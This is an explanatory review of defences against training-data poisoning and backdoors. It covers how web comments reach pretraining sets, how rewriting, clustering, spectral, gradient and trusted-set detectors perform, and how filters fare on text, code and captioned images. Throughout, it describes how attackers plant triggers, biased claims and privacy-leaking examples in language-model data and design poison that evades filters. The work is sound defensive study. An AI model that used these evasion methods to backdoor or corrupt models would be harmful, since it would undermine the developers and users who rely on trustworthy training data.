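Confident learning is therefore most useful for deciding which labels a person should check first. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends using it this way when poisoned examples have wrong labels. A reviewer who looks at the original record can correct D's label and keep the example, whereas automatic deletion would lose a real example of fraud.

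### How many poisoned comments survive the filters for web text

Text for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training a language model, mostly has no labels to check. Curators instead filter web pages by length, repetition, language and quality. Some also use perplexity filters, which drop unpredictable text, or scan code for malicious content.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment that an attacker posts on someone else's web page would reach a training dataset. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that the page accepts comments, that the comment remains after text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

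For the first figure, the team searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived pages, not on the live sites, with short poisoned questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the text extraction software and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

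| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.44% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

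Graf and colleagues found that the filters discarded more than 94% of poisoned pages, but pages with their original comments also passed only 7.2% of the time. Replacing those comments with poison had no significant effect, so the filters were rejecting the pages for other reasons. The filters score whole documents, and the poisoned text averaged only 37.5 words. The team also used a language model to revise comments repeatedly in response to the filters' results, and survival did not significantly improve. This too suggests that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Stricter filters of the same kind would therefore discard clean pages at about the same rate as poisoned ones.

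The losses still mean that an attack takes more work. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get that many into the dataset. However, most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would have to try only about 6,300, so a defender shouldn't rely on the larger figure.

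Other parts of the estimate may overstate what an attacker could do. In the team's platform count, only 23% of the pages with comments had a form that worked without an account, and sites may have moderators or spam protection that an archived page doesn't show. The filter rates come from a single pipeline, and other developers' filters may pass a higher or lower share.

Text extraction did completely stop poison placed in advertisements, as a side effect of how websites display them. Advertisements let outsiders put their own words on many websites at once. Among more than a million advertising slots in archived pages, the team found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and still found no advertiser-written text in the output.

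To see whether surviving comments would matter, Graf and colleagues trained language models on data containing statements that favored one company over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 52.5% without poison and 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training text. Further training on clean examples of instructions and conversations removed most of the effect, at least for this kind of bias, lowering the poisoned model's figure to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model.

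Graf and colleagues propose changes to how the pipeline handles comments, but they did not test these changes. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, which would block poisoned data that arrives through comments but lose useful discussions. Curators could also compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added comments as higher risk.

### Rewriting text with a model

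Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rewriting. For pages that had passed every filter, they used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed nearly all the poison that depended on exact characters. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish remained in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetitions of a question remained in 1.0%. In a third test, where the poison paired a trigger with harmful answers, the answers remained in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. A model trained on the rewritten text would still be exposed to the harmful answers, but rarely together with the trigger.

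Claims that one company was better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, as one would expect from a process designed to preserve meaning. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against triggers made of unusual strings, but a weak one against fluent false claims. A topic or ordinary phrase used as a trigger might also survive, but the team did not test this. The developer also has to pay for a model to process the whole dataset, and rewriting may introduce errors.

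### Automated curation of images

Developers of large image models also select much of their data automatically, for example by keeping web images that match their captions or resemble a trusted collection. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes adding a detector for poisoned images to this process. The detector uses ImageBind, an existing model, to turn each image into an embedding, and a simple classifier trained to separate normal embeddings from poisoned ones. It takes little compute because ImageBind needs no further training.

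The detectors were built from 500 normal images and 500 altered ones. The best version, which used an SVM, made no mistakes on held-out images, even when it trained on only 100 of the 1,000. The tests used 176,200 images in total, including two collections of faces that the detectors had not trained on, and the SVM again did best. It did less well against an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool a model, although that test had only 100 altered images.

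The altered images were adversarial examples, which make an already trained model misclassify them. The main set reduced an existing classifier's accuracy from 99.57% to 8.45%. But an image that fools a trained model will not necessarily corrupt a model that trains on it, and Gupta and Passerone did not train any model on these images. Their results show that a classifier can learn to recognise certain kinds of pixel changes from examples. To find out whether the detector prevents poisoning, they would have to compare a model trained on the full poisoned dataset with one trained only on the images that the detector accepted.

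## Poison detectors for labelled data

A neural network processes an example in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list from a late layer is the example's internal representation, and it reflects the features the network uses to choose a label. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. A network trained on these pictures learns to label both them and genuine speed limit signs as speed limits, but it relies partly on the sticker for the poisoned pictures and on the printed number for the genuine ones. The two kinds of picture should therefore have different representations.

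Several detectors search for such differences. The defender does a full training run on the suspect data, then looks within each class for a group of examples whose representations differ from the rest. These detectors can catch a poisoned example that ordinary cleaning would miss because its values are typical and its label is correct, but only if the trigger changes the example's representation.

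### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes recording the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training example. The defender sorts the examples by class, reduces each output to about ten numbers, and uses k-means clustering to split each class into two groups of examples with similar outputs.

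K-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the class, so the defender also has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable test that Chen and colleagues tried leaves one group out, trains a new model on everything else and uses it to label the missing group. If *l* examples get the label they already had and *p* get the most common other label, the score is *l*/*p*, and a score below 1 suggests poison. In a poisoned speed limit class, the new model should label most of the genuine signs as speed limits and most of the stickered stop signs as stop signs. In the experiments, poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less and clean groups scored 3.54 or more. However, each test requires another training run.

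Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes much less computation. It relies on an unpoisoned class usually splitting about evenly, while a lightly poisoned one does not. But two of the unpoisoned classes split 70 to 30, and a class of warning signs that was 30% poisoned split 71 to 29, so size alone could not distinguish them.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the representations put 99.97% of examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw images. It grouped every traffic sign and film review correctly. The poisoned film reviews were positive ones labeled as negative, with a signature at the end as the trigger. An analyst who listed the main words in the smaller group would have seen the signature along with "good" and "fun".

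These attacks poisoned 10% to 33% of a class and gave the poisoned examples false labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because poisoned examples still resemble their original class. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples belong to the class they are labelled as, so that mismatch disappears. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested activation clustering against four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images. It cut the success rate of one attack from 91.2% to 4.3% but left the other three almost unchanged, at between 89% and 94%.

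### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. Their method has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take the internal representation R(x) of every example with a given label.
3. Subtract the average representation of that class, R̄.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
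5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and delete one and a half times that many from the class, starting with the highest scores.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on what is left.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the method works and how it fails. The class in this illustration has eight clean examples, four at (0, 1) and four at (0, −1), and two poisoned examples that share one point. The table compares poison at (5, 0) with poison at (1, 0).

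| | Poison at (5, 0) | Poison at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Class average | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Clean examples minus the average | (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 1) or (−0.2, −1) |
| Poisoned examples minus the average | (4, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| Sum of squares, horizontal | 40 | 1.6 |
| Sum of squares, vertical | 8 | 8 |
| Direction of greatest variance | horizontal | vertical |
| Score of each clean example | 1 | 1 |
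| Score of each poisoned example | 16 | 0 |

When the poison is at (5, 0), the two poisoned examples account for most of the variation, so the main direction points toward them. They score 16, and the clean examples score 1. A defender who allows for two poisoned examples deletes three examples, in this case both poisoned ones and one clean one. When the poison is at (1, 0), the clean examples account for more of the variation than the poison does, so the main direction is vertical. The poisoned examples then score 0, which makes them look the least suspicious, and the defender deletes three clean examples and leaves both poisoned ones in the data.

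The main direction turns when the poison is √5, or about 2.2, from the centre of the clean examples. If there were only one poisoned example, it would turn at a distance of 3. Poison therefore gets harder to detect as it gets rarer. Tran and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their method separates the two groups reliably if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be 7.7σ apart, and if 1% is poisoned, they must be 24.5σ apart. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example with poison at (5, 0), the squared distance is 25 and the formula asks for 30, yet the method works.

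Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images that carried a false label and a small mark, such as a single changed pixel. In their main results, deletion left at most 57 of the 250 poisoned images and at most 7 of the 500. It reduced the attacks' success rate from between 74% and 100% to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without the poisoned images. The method also worked when the team merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean examples more varied, but it did not work when applied directly to the pixels.

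The method deletes many clean examples because it removes the same number from every class. A limit of 250 means 375 deletions in each of ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean. On an unpoisoned dataset, the method would delete 3,750 clean images because it has no way to indicate that it found no poison. If the bank allowed for 250 poisoned rows in a week with 10,000 recorded frauds, it would lose 375 of those frauds, or 3.75%.

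### Rescaling before scoring

SPECTRE, a later detector, addresses the failure in the right-hand column of the table. The clean examples there varied a lot vertically and hardly at all horizontally, so a horizontal shift of 1 was unusual, but the earlier method compared only raw distances. SPECTRE estimates how much the clean examples vary in each direction and rescales the representations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. If their horizontal standard deviation were 0.1, rescaling would put the poison ten units from their centre instead of one and leave the vertical distances unchanged.

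The spread of the clean examples is hard to estimate from data that includes the poison, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which are designed to limit the influence of a small share of corrupted values. It then gives each example a score that combines several directions, picks the class that looks most affected, and deletes the highest-scoring examples from that class only. Like the spectral signature method, it needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples.

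SPECTRE's developers compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, both reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. With 250, the attack succeeded 88% of the time after the spectral signature method and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125, the spectral signature method deleted clean images instead of poison, and the success rate rose from 63% to 83%. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison in similar tests with 250 images, so the outcome seems to depend on details such as the classes involved. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also cites the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well.

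SPECTRE did less well in later comparisons by other teams. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave SPECTRE the targeted class and the number of poisoned images, which no company would know. Even with this information, it found an average of 86% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on two datasets with more classes, across a range of attacks. In Han and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of one of the four clean-label backdoors to 12% but left the others at 56%, 76% and 90%.

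### Poison that stays close to clean data

All three methods assume that poisoned examples lie away from the clean ones in the network's representation. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) identifies this as the weakness of detectors that look for anomalies, because an attacker can design poison that lies close to the clean examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the spectral signature method as dependent on the representation. The method works best when the network has already gathered a class's clean examples into a fairly compact cluster and the poison adds a distinct direction.

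*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signature method on poison whose trigger is not visible during training. The test favoured the defence, which was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it found none, and in the best case it found almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15. From the right-hand column of the table, one would expect a result of zero, since poison near the centre of a class gets the lowest scores.

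*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced a clean-label attack that makes small changes to images so that training on them pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Han and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against EPIC, the defence proposed in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. EPIC computes each example's gradient, which shows how that example would change the model, and drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It dropped about 40% of the 50,000 images but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned ones on average, while deleting the same number at random would have caught about 200. The poisoned images were therefore less likely than clean ones to look isolated.

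Those attacks might have evaded detection simply because of how they work. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied adaptive attackers, who design the poison around the defence. The paper presented three attacks that got past filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the same kind of matrix calculation that spectral signatures use. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

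Koh and colleagues also found that many older attacks, which weren't designed to evade defences, failed against the same filters. A detector can therefore stop an attacker who doesn't plan for it. Koh and colleagues designed their own attacks to raise the overall error, which a test on clean data would reveal.

Chen and colleagues argued that evading their method would be hard because the attacker does not control the network's design or training, and so would need poison that blends in with the clean data whatever design and training the company chooses. Qi, Xie and colleagues challenged this kind of argument in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) with an attack called Adap-Blend. It uses cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the trigger alone no longer distinguishes the poison.

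Yang, Huang and colleagues tested detectors against the Adap-Blend attack on three image datasets. SPECTRE found 83% of the poison on CIFAR-10 but only 17% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. FLARE, a 2025 detector that combines representations from several layers, found 1% or less on every dataset. AGPD, which examines the gradients that the examples produce, found at least 94% on all three, so a detector that relies on a different signal can still work against Adap-Blend. However, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photos in 200 classes, AGPD also flagged 33% of the clean images.

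### One poisoned image in the trusted set

A defender who has a trusted set can compare suspect examples with it instead of looking for whatever is unusual. This helps only if the trusted set is clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of contamination by giving 100 trusted images from CIFAR-10 to a leading detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images. The detector caught 99.95% of the poisoned images in a simple backdoor attack when all 100 trusted images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

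Other defences that use trusted data were less fragile, but all of them performed worse when some of that data was corrupted. A method for removing backdoors from trained models reduced the attack success rate to 12.6% with a clean trusted set, but the rate was 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 trusted images were poisoned. A method for training on mislabelled data lost about nine percentage points of accuracy, but only when 20 of its 100 trusted examples had wrong labels.

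A company cannot avoid this problem by picking the trusted set at random. If 1% of its data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains at least one poisoned example 63% of the time. Someone has to check the sample, and Zeng and colleagues measured how well people do this. They recruited 48 experts from three data labelling companies and prepared 16 datasets, each with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. Three experts inspected each dataset.

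The experts caught 91.7% of the poison when the attack had changed only the labels, and about 89% when it had changed both labels and images. When the attack had changed only the images, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% for random guessing. The experts also flagged 9% of the clean images.

Zeng and colleagues used each of five automated methods to pick the 100 images in each class most likely to be clean. People did much better than these methods when labels had changed, but worse than most of them when only the images had changed. None of the methods was dependable. For example, choosing the images with the lowest spectral scores gave a cleaner sample than random choice against two attacks and a slightly dirtier one against two others.

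These photos were small, and people might notice more in larger ones. Still, the results suggest that inspection is a good way to find wrong labels but can't reliably show that an example is clean. Unlike an image dataset, the bank's data can be checked against outside evidence, because the bank can build its trusted set from payments it has confirmed with customers. A confirmed payment could still be a genuine purchase that an attacker made to plant a trigger.

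Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, tries to select a clean set automatically. It assumes that a model trained on clean data will predict poisoned data badly. It weights every example, adjusting the weights so that a model trained mainly on highly weighted examples makes large errors on the rest. It repeats this several times with slightly altered copies of the data, averages the weights, and takes the highest-weighted examples from each class. It produced completely clean sets under a wide range of attacks.

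Meta-Sift can select 1,000 clean images correctly and still be a poor filter for the whole dataset, because its ranking may not identify which of the other 49,000 are poisoned. Han and colleagues used the ranking in reverse and deleted the 1,000 lowest-ranked images of CIFAR-10. In the three attacks they tried, this removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images.

### SAGE: learning from two confirmed poisoned images

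Two detectors from late 2026 use trusted data in different ways. Both teams tested them on public image benchmarks that the researchers had poisoned themselves, and did not use company data or tabular records like the bank's.

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, uses examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned as well as examples confirmed as clean. On CIFAR-10 it needs only 22 of them, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is far too few to train a classifier on, so the team trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar images similar representations. SAGE then compares every suspect image with the 22 and calculates

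g = Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. It deletes the suspect image if g is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ = 10 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.9, g is 0.85 and SAGE deletes it. If that similarity is 0.6, g is 0.21 and SAGE keeps it, because the 20 clean images outvote the two poisoned ones unless the suspect image is much more similar to the poisoned ones.

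Han and colleagues first tried three clean-label attacks that need no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Each used 500 poisoned images at one of three strengths. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them on average and lost between 272 and 506 clean images, which is 1% of the clean data or less. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the loss was lower, at about 180 to 220. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in 0% to 5% with SAGE. Each setting had only 20 trials, so 5% is a single success.

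In one of the three attacks, accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% after SAGE cleaned the data. The images SAGE removed are probably not the cause, because a rival defence that deleted only about 200 images ended with the same accuracy. This suggests that the team trained its undefended models differently.

SAGE's results were weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images but also discarded 61 clean ones, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. Against the four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success rates from about 90% to between 13% and 46%. Activation clustering and SPECTRE did better than SAGE against one of these attacks and much worse against the other three.

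The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. If the verified set lacks a class, there are no verified examples from that class to compare its clean images with.

Han and colleagues do not report running SAGE on unpoisoned data. Their formula makes every score 0 when no poison has been confirmed, because every gⱼ is 0, so SAGE deletes nothing. It therefore cannot discover an attack that nobody suspects. If an expert wrongly confirmed two clean images as poisoned, SAGE would delete clean images that resembled them, but the team did not measure how many.

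SAGE is thus most useful after an incident, when investigators have found a few poisoned examples and want to find the rest. It checks 50,000 images in four minutes on one graphics card because it requires no training on the suspect data. An attacker could respond by making the poisoned examples less alike. Han and colleagues acknowledge this but leave testing it to future work.

### SCR: subtracting what clean examples explain

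SCR (November 2026) needs clean, trusted examples, 30 per class by default, but no previously identified poison. The defender trains a network on the suspect data. For each suspect example, SCR finds the weighted average of trusted representations from the same class that is closest to the example's own representation. It then subtracts this average, which leaves the part of the representation that the trusted examples don't account for.

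This works in the case where spectral signatures failed. Suppose the trusted set includes clean examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the poison is at (1, 0). A clean example at (0, 1) matches a trusted one exactly, so its remainder is (0, 0). The average of trusted examples closest to the poison is their midpoint, (0, 0), so the poison's remainder is (1, 0). The poison stands out because the remainders no longer contain the clean examples' large vertical variation.

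A large remainder can also mean that the trusted set is missing some ordinary kind of example. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many examples in a class share, and flags the class only if this shift is far stronger than is typical of the other classes. Within a flagged class, it scores each example by how far its remainder points in the shared direction, and deletes those that score well above the trusted examples.

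Yang, Huang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors. They used twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the average true-positive rate, then the average false-positive rate, for SCR and the three strongest rivals:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
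| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SCR's consistency is more impressive than its averages. It found at least 98% of the poison in every test, including Adap-Blend and an attack with only about 50 poisoned images, while each of the other detectors failed badly against at least one attack on each dataset. On the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, SCR flagged no class and deleted nothing. All twelve attacks predate SCR, so the tests don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

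The low false-positive rates understate the harm to the attacked class, because SCR deletes examples only from flagged classes. If it flagged only the attacked class, a rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 means it deleted nearly 1,000 of that class's 5,000 genuine images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where a class has 500 images, the average rates mean it deleted more than 200. When the team trained new models on the remaining data, the attack success rate fell below 1% and overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the attacked class was two to four percentage points lower than if they had removed only the poison.

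SCR also needs many trusted images when a dataset has many classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200, so 30 images per class means verifying 6,000 images, or 6% of the dataset. Detection got worse with very small trusted sets and improved little beyond 30 images per class. A single poisoned image harmed the detector that Zeng and colleagues tested, so a company would want to know how SCR performs when a few of its trusted images are wrong.

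SCR's rule for flagging classes assumes that the attacker targets a single class and that there are many others to compare it with. The rule takes the median shift across classes and flags any class whose shift exceeds that median by more than ten times the typical deviation. The bank's classifier has only two classes, legitimate and fraudulent. The median of two shifts lies halfway between them, so both deviate from it equally, and the larger can never be more than one typical deviation above it. SCR would therefore flag neither class, however much poison it contained.

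When Yang, Huang and colleagues dropped the rule, SCR found the same share of the poison but also flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images. The bank would therefore need another way to decide when a class is suspicious before it could use SCR on payments.

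## Poison detectors for text, code and captioned images

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and their successors look for odd examples within each class, but most data for language models has no classes. An example may be a passage of text, a question with its answer, or a task description with the code that performs it. The captioned images used to train models that search for or describe pictures usually have no fixed classes either. Detectors for such data have to compare examples in other ways, such as by how predictable the text is or how closely it resembles other text.

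### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens, *ConfGuard* (2025) defines it as

PPL = (1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ))^(1/m)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Suppose an attacker inserts a rare string as a trigger, and the model gives it a probability of 1/1,024. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16.

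A perplexity filter removes texts that score above a threshold. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text, sets the threshold from percentiles of clean sentences' scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile removes about 5% of clean text, whether or not the data is poisoned. ONION, a related method, deletes only the single words that make a sentence much less predictable.

Both methods assume that poisoned text reads badly, which is true of some attacks. The poison in *Winter Soldier* (2025) was undisguised, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. But an attacker can use a good language model to write the poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers from a dishonest data supplier had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the honest answers, so a filter that removed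 the highest-perplexity answers would have discarded honest ones first.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found the same pattern in data that developers have a reason to want. Their BenchDoor attacks plant a backdoor through training data that also improves a model's score on a public benchmark. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs from three tasks, and set the filter to flag at most 5% of the clean ones:

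| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of the inputs at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the filter did worse than chance. In the last two tasks the trigger was a subject, such as AI, and the attacker only had to choose ordinary sentences about it.

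Wu and colleagues also tried removing the examples whose answers a model still predicted badly after two passes through the poisoned data. This failed even more completely. In two tasks, the poisoned answer had a smaller error than the clean one in every pair compared, and in the exam task it did in 97% of pairs. A filter that removed the examples with the smallest errors would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues' method for tables already removes rows with unusually small errors as well as large ones.

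Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. For perplexity, this would mean removing low-scoring text, which includes a lot of clean text such as standard phrases and simple questions. An attacker who knew that a company removed both extremes could write poisoned text that scores in the middle.

### Embedding detectors and model judges

Companies often adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on questions and answers that users contribute. For example, a bank might train a support chatbot on its customers' conversations. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether filters can find poison in such data. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking exchanges about mathematics, meant to make the finished model reveal questions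 that other users had contributed.

Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, which flag the texts that least resemble the rest. CVDD learns a representation of normal text, DATE trains a model on word-level and sequence-level tasks, and SIK converts text embeddings into a sparser set of features. Furukawa and Oprea ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They set the cut-off to flag 2% of the examples, close to the true share of poison, which a company would not know.

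The fourth filter was a language model instructed to judge whether each example suited the task, responded to the question, was safe, protected confidential information and respected the model's safeguards.

They compared the filters by F1-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds nothing, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. These are the best results for each filter:

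| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, answers only | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| DATE, questions only | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| Model judge, questions and answers | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |
| SIK, answers only | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |

Five of the ten set-ups found no poison. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so flagging examples at random would give a precision of about 2%. Only CVDD did better. DATE had reasonable recall, but its precision was so low that it must have flagged far more than the intended 2% of the data.

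Even the best filter left about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in place. In another experiment, Furukawa and Oprea found that with 50 poisoned examples, one model repeated 8.8% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. Filtering with CVDD would therefore probably not have prevented the leak.

The judge had little reason to flag the poisoned examples, because they were relevant, polite and mostly correct. A judge that reads one example at a time can assess its content but not what a hundred similar examples will teach a model. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) likewise warns that screening out harmful content is not enough to make fine-tuning data safe. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that still worked against all 11 data-level defences they tested, and they advise also auditing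 the trained model.

### What a single example would teach the model

A detector can also examine each example's gradient, as EPIC and AGPD do for images. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose doing this for fine-tuning data without comparing examples with one another. They expect a clean example's gradient to lie mainly in a few directions that fit what the model has already learned, and a poisoned example's gradient to be more spread out because it has to train the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

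GradSentry computes the gradient for the model's last layer and breaks it down into its 16 strongest directions. If pⱼ is direction j's share of their total strength, the score is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. On a poisoned dataset the scores should form two peaks, and the method sets its threshold in the dip between them. If it finds no clear dip, it sets the threshold to 0.7.

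Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, using four question-answering datasets and four backdoor attacks that each poisoned 10% of the examples. It found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It was less precise on the WebQA dataset, where its F1-scores of 0.70 to 0.73 imply that it also discarded 8% to 10% of the clean examples. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, found only about 89% of the poison in WebQA but discarded no clean examples. The attacks on WebQA also failed after GraCeFul's filtering, despite the poison it missed.

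With ONION, the attacks in the same tests still succeeded more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 combinations, and the models' accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points.

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about half an hour to an hour and a half for 100,000 examples. However, all four attacks taught the model to add the same web link to its answers, which is a conspicuous change. Gradients might reveal less about poison whose answers look ordinary, like that in the crowdsourcing test.

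### Scanning code for planted flaws

Developers train code-writing models on pairs of descriptions and programs, many of which come from public repositories. An attacker can replace a secure program with one that does the same job but has a security flaw, and leave the description unchanged. This attack leaves no trigger to find, but software companies already have tools that look for security flaws. Static analysers, for example, examine code without running it. Semgrep, the static analyser used in this test, compares code with a library of known unsafe patterns.

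Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, compared Semgrep with spectral signatures and activation clustering on 1,200 Python examples. Improta replaced 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the programs with flawed versions and trained three small code models on each dataset. The two representation-based methods need a trained model, so their results varied from one model to another:

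| Method | F1 at 5% poison | F1 at 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.34 |
| Semgrep | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Activation clustering reached at most 0.40, at 20% poison. It was also unstable on clean data, flagging from about 1% to 61% of the examples depending on the model and the clustering method.

On the clean dataset, Semgrep wrongly flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples (7.6%). When the data contained 60 flawed programs, it found 35 of them and flagged 80 clean ones. With 240 flawed programs, it found 149 and flagged 38 clean ones. Recall therefore rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. F1 rose mainly because precision rises when poison is more common.

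False alarms also fell by 53 as Improta replaced 240 secure programs with flawed ones. This suggests that many alarms came from secure solutions to risky tasks, such as running a system command safely. If so, a company that deleted everything Semgrep flagged would lose some of the examples that teach a model to do these tasks properly.

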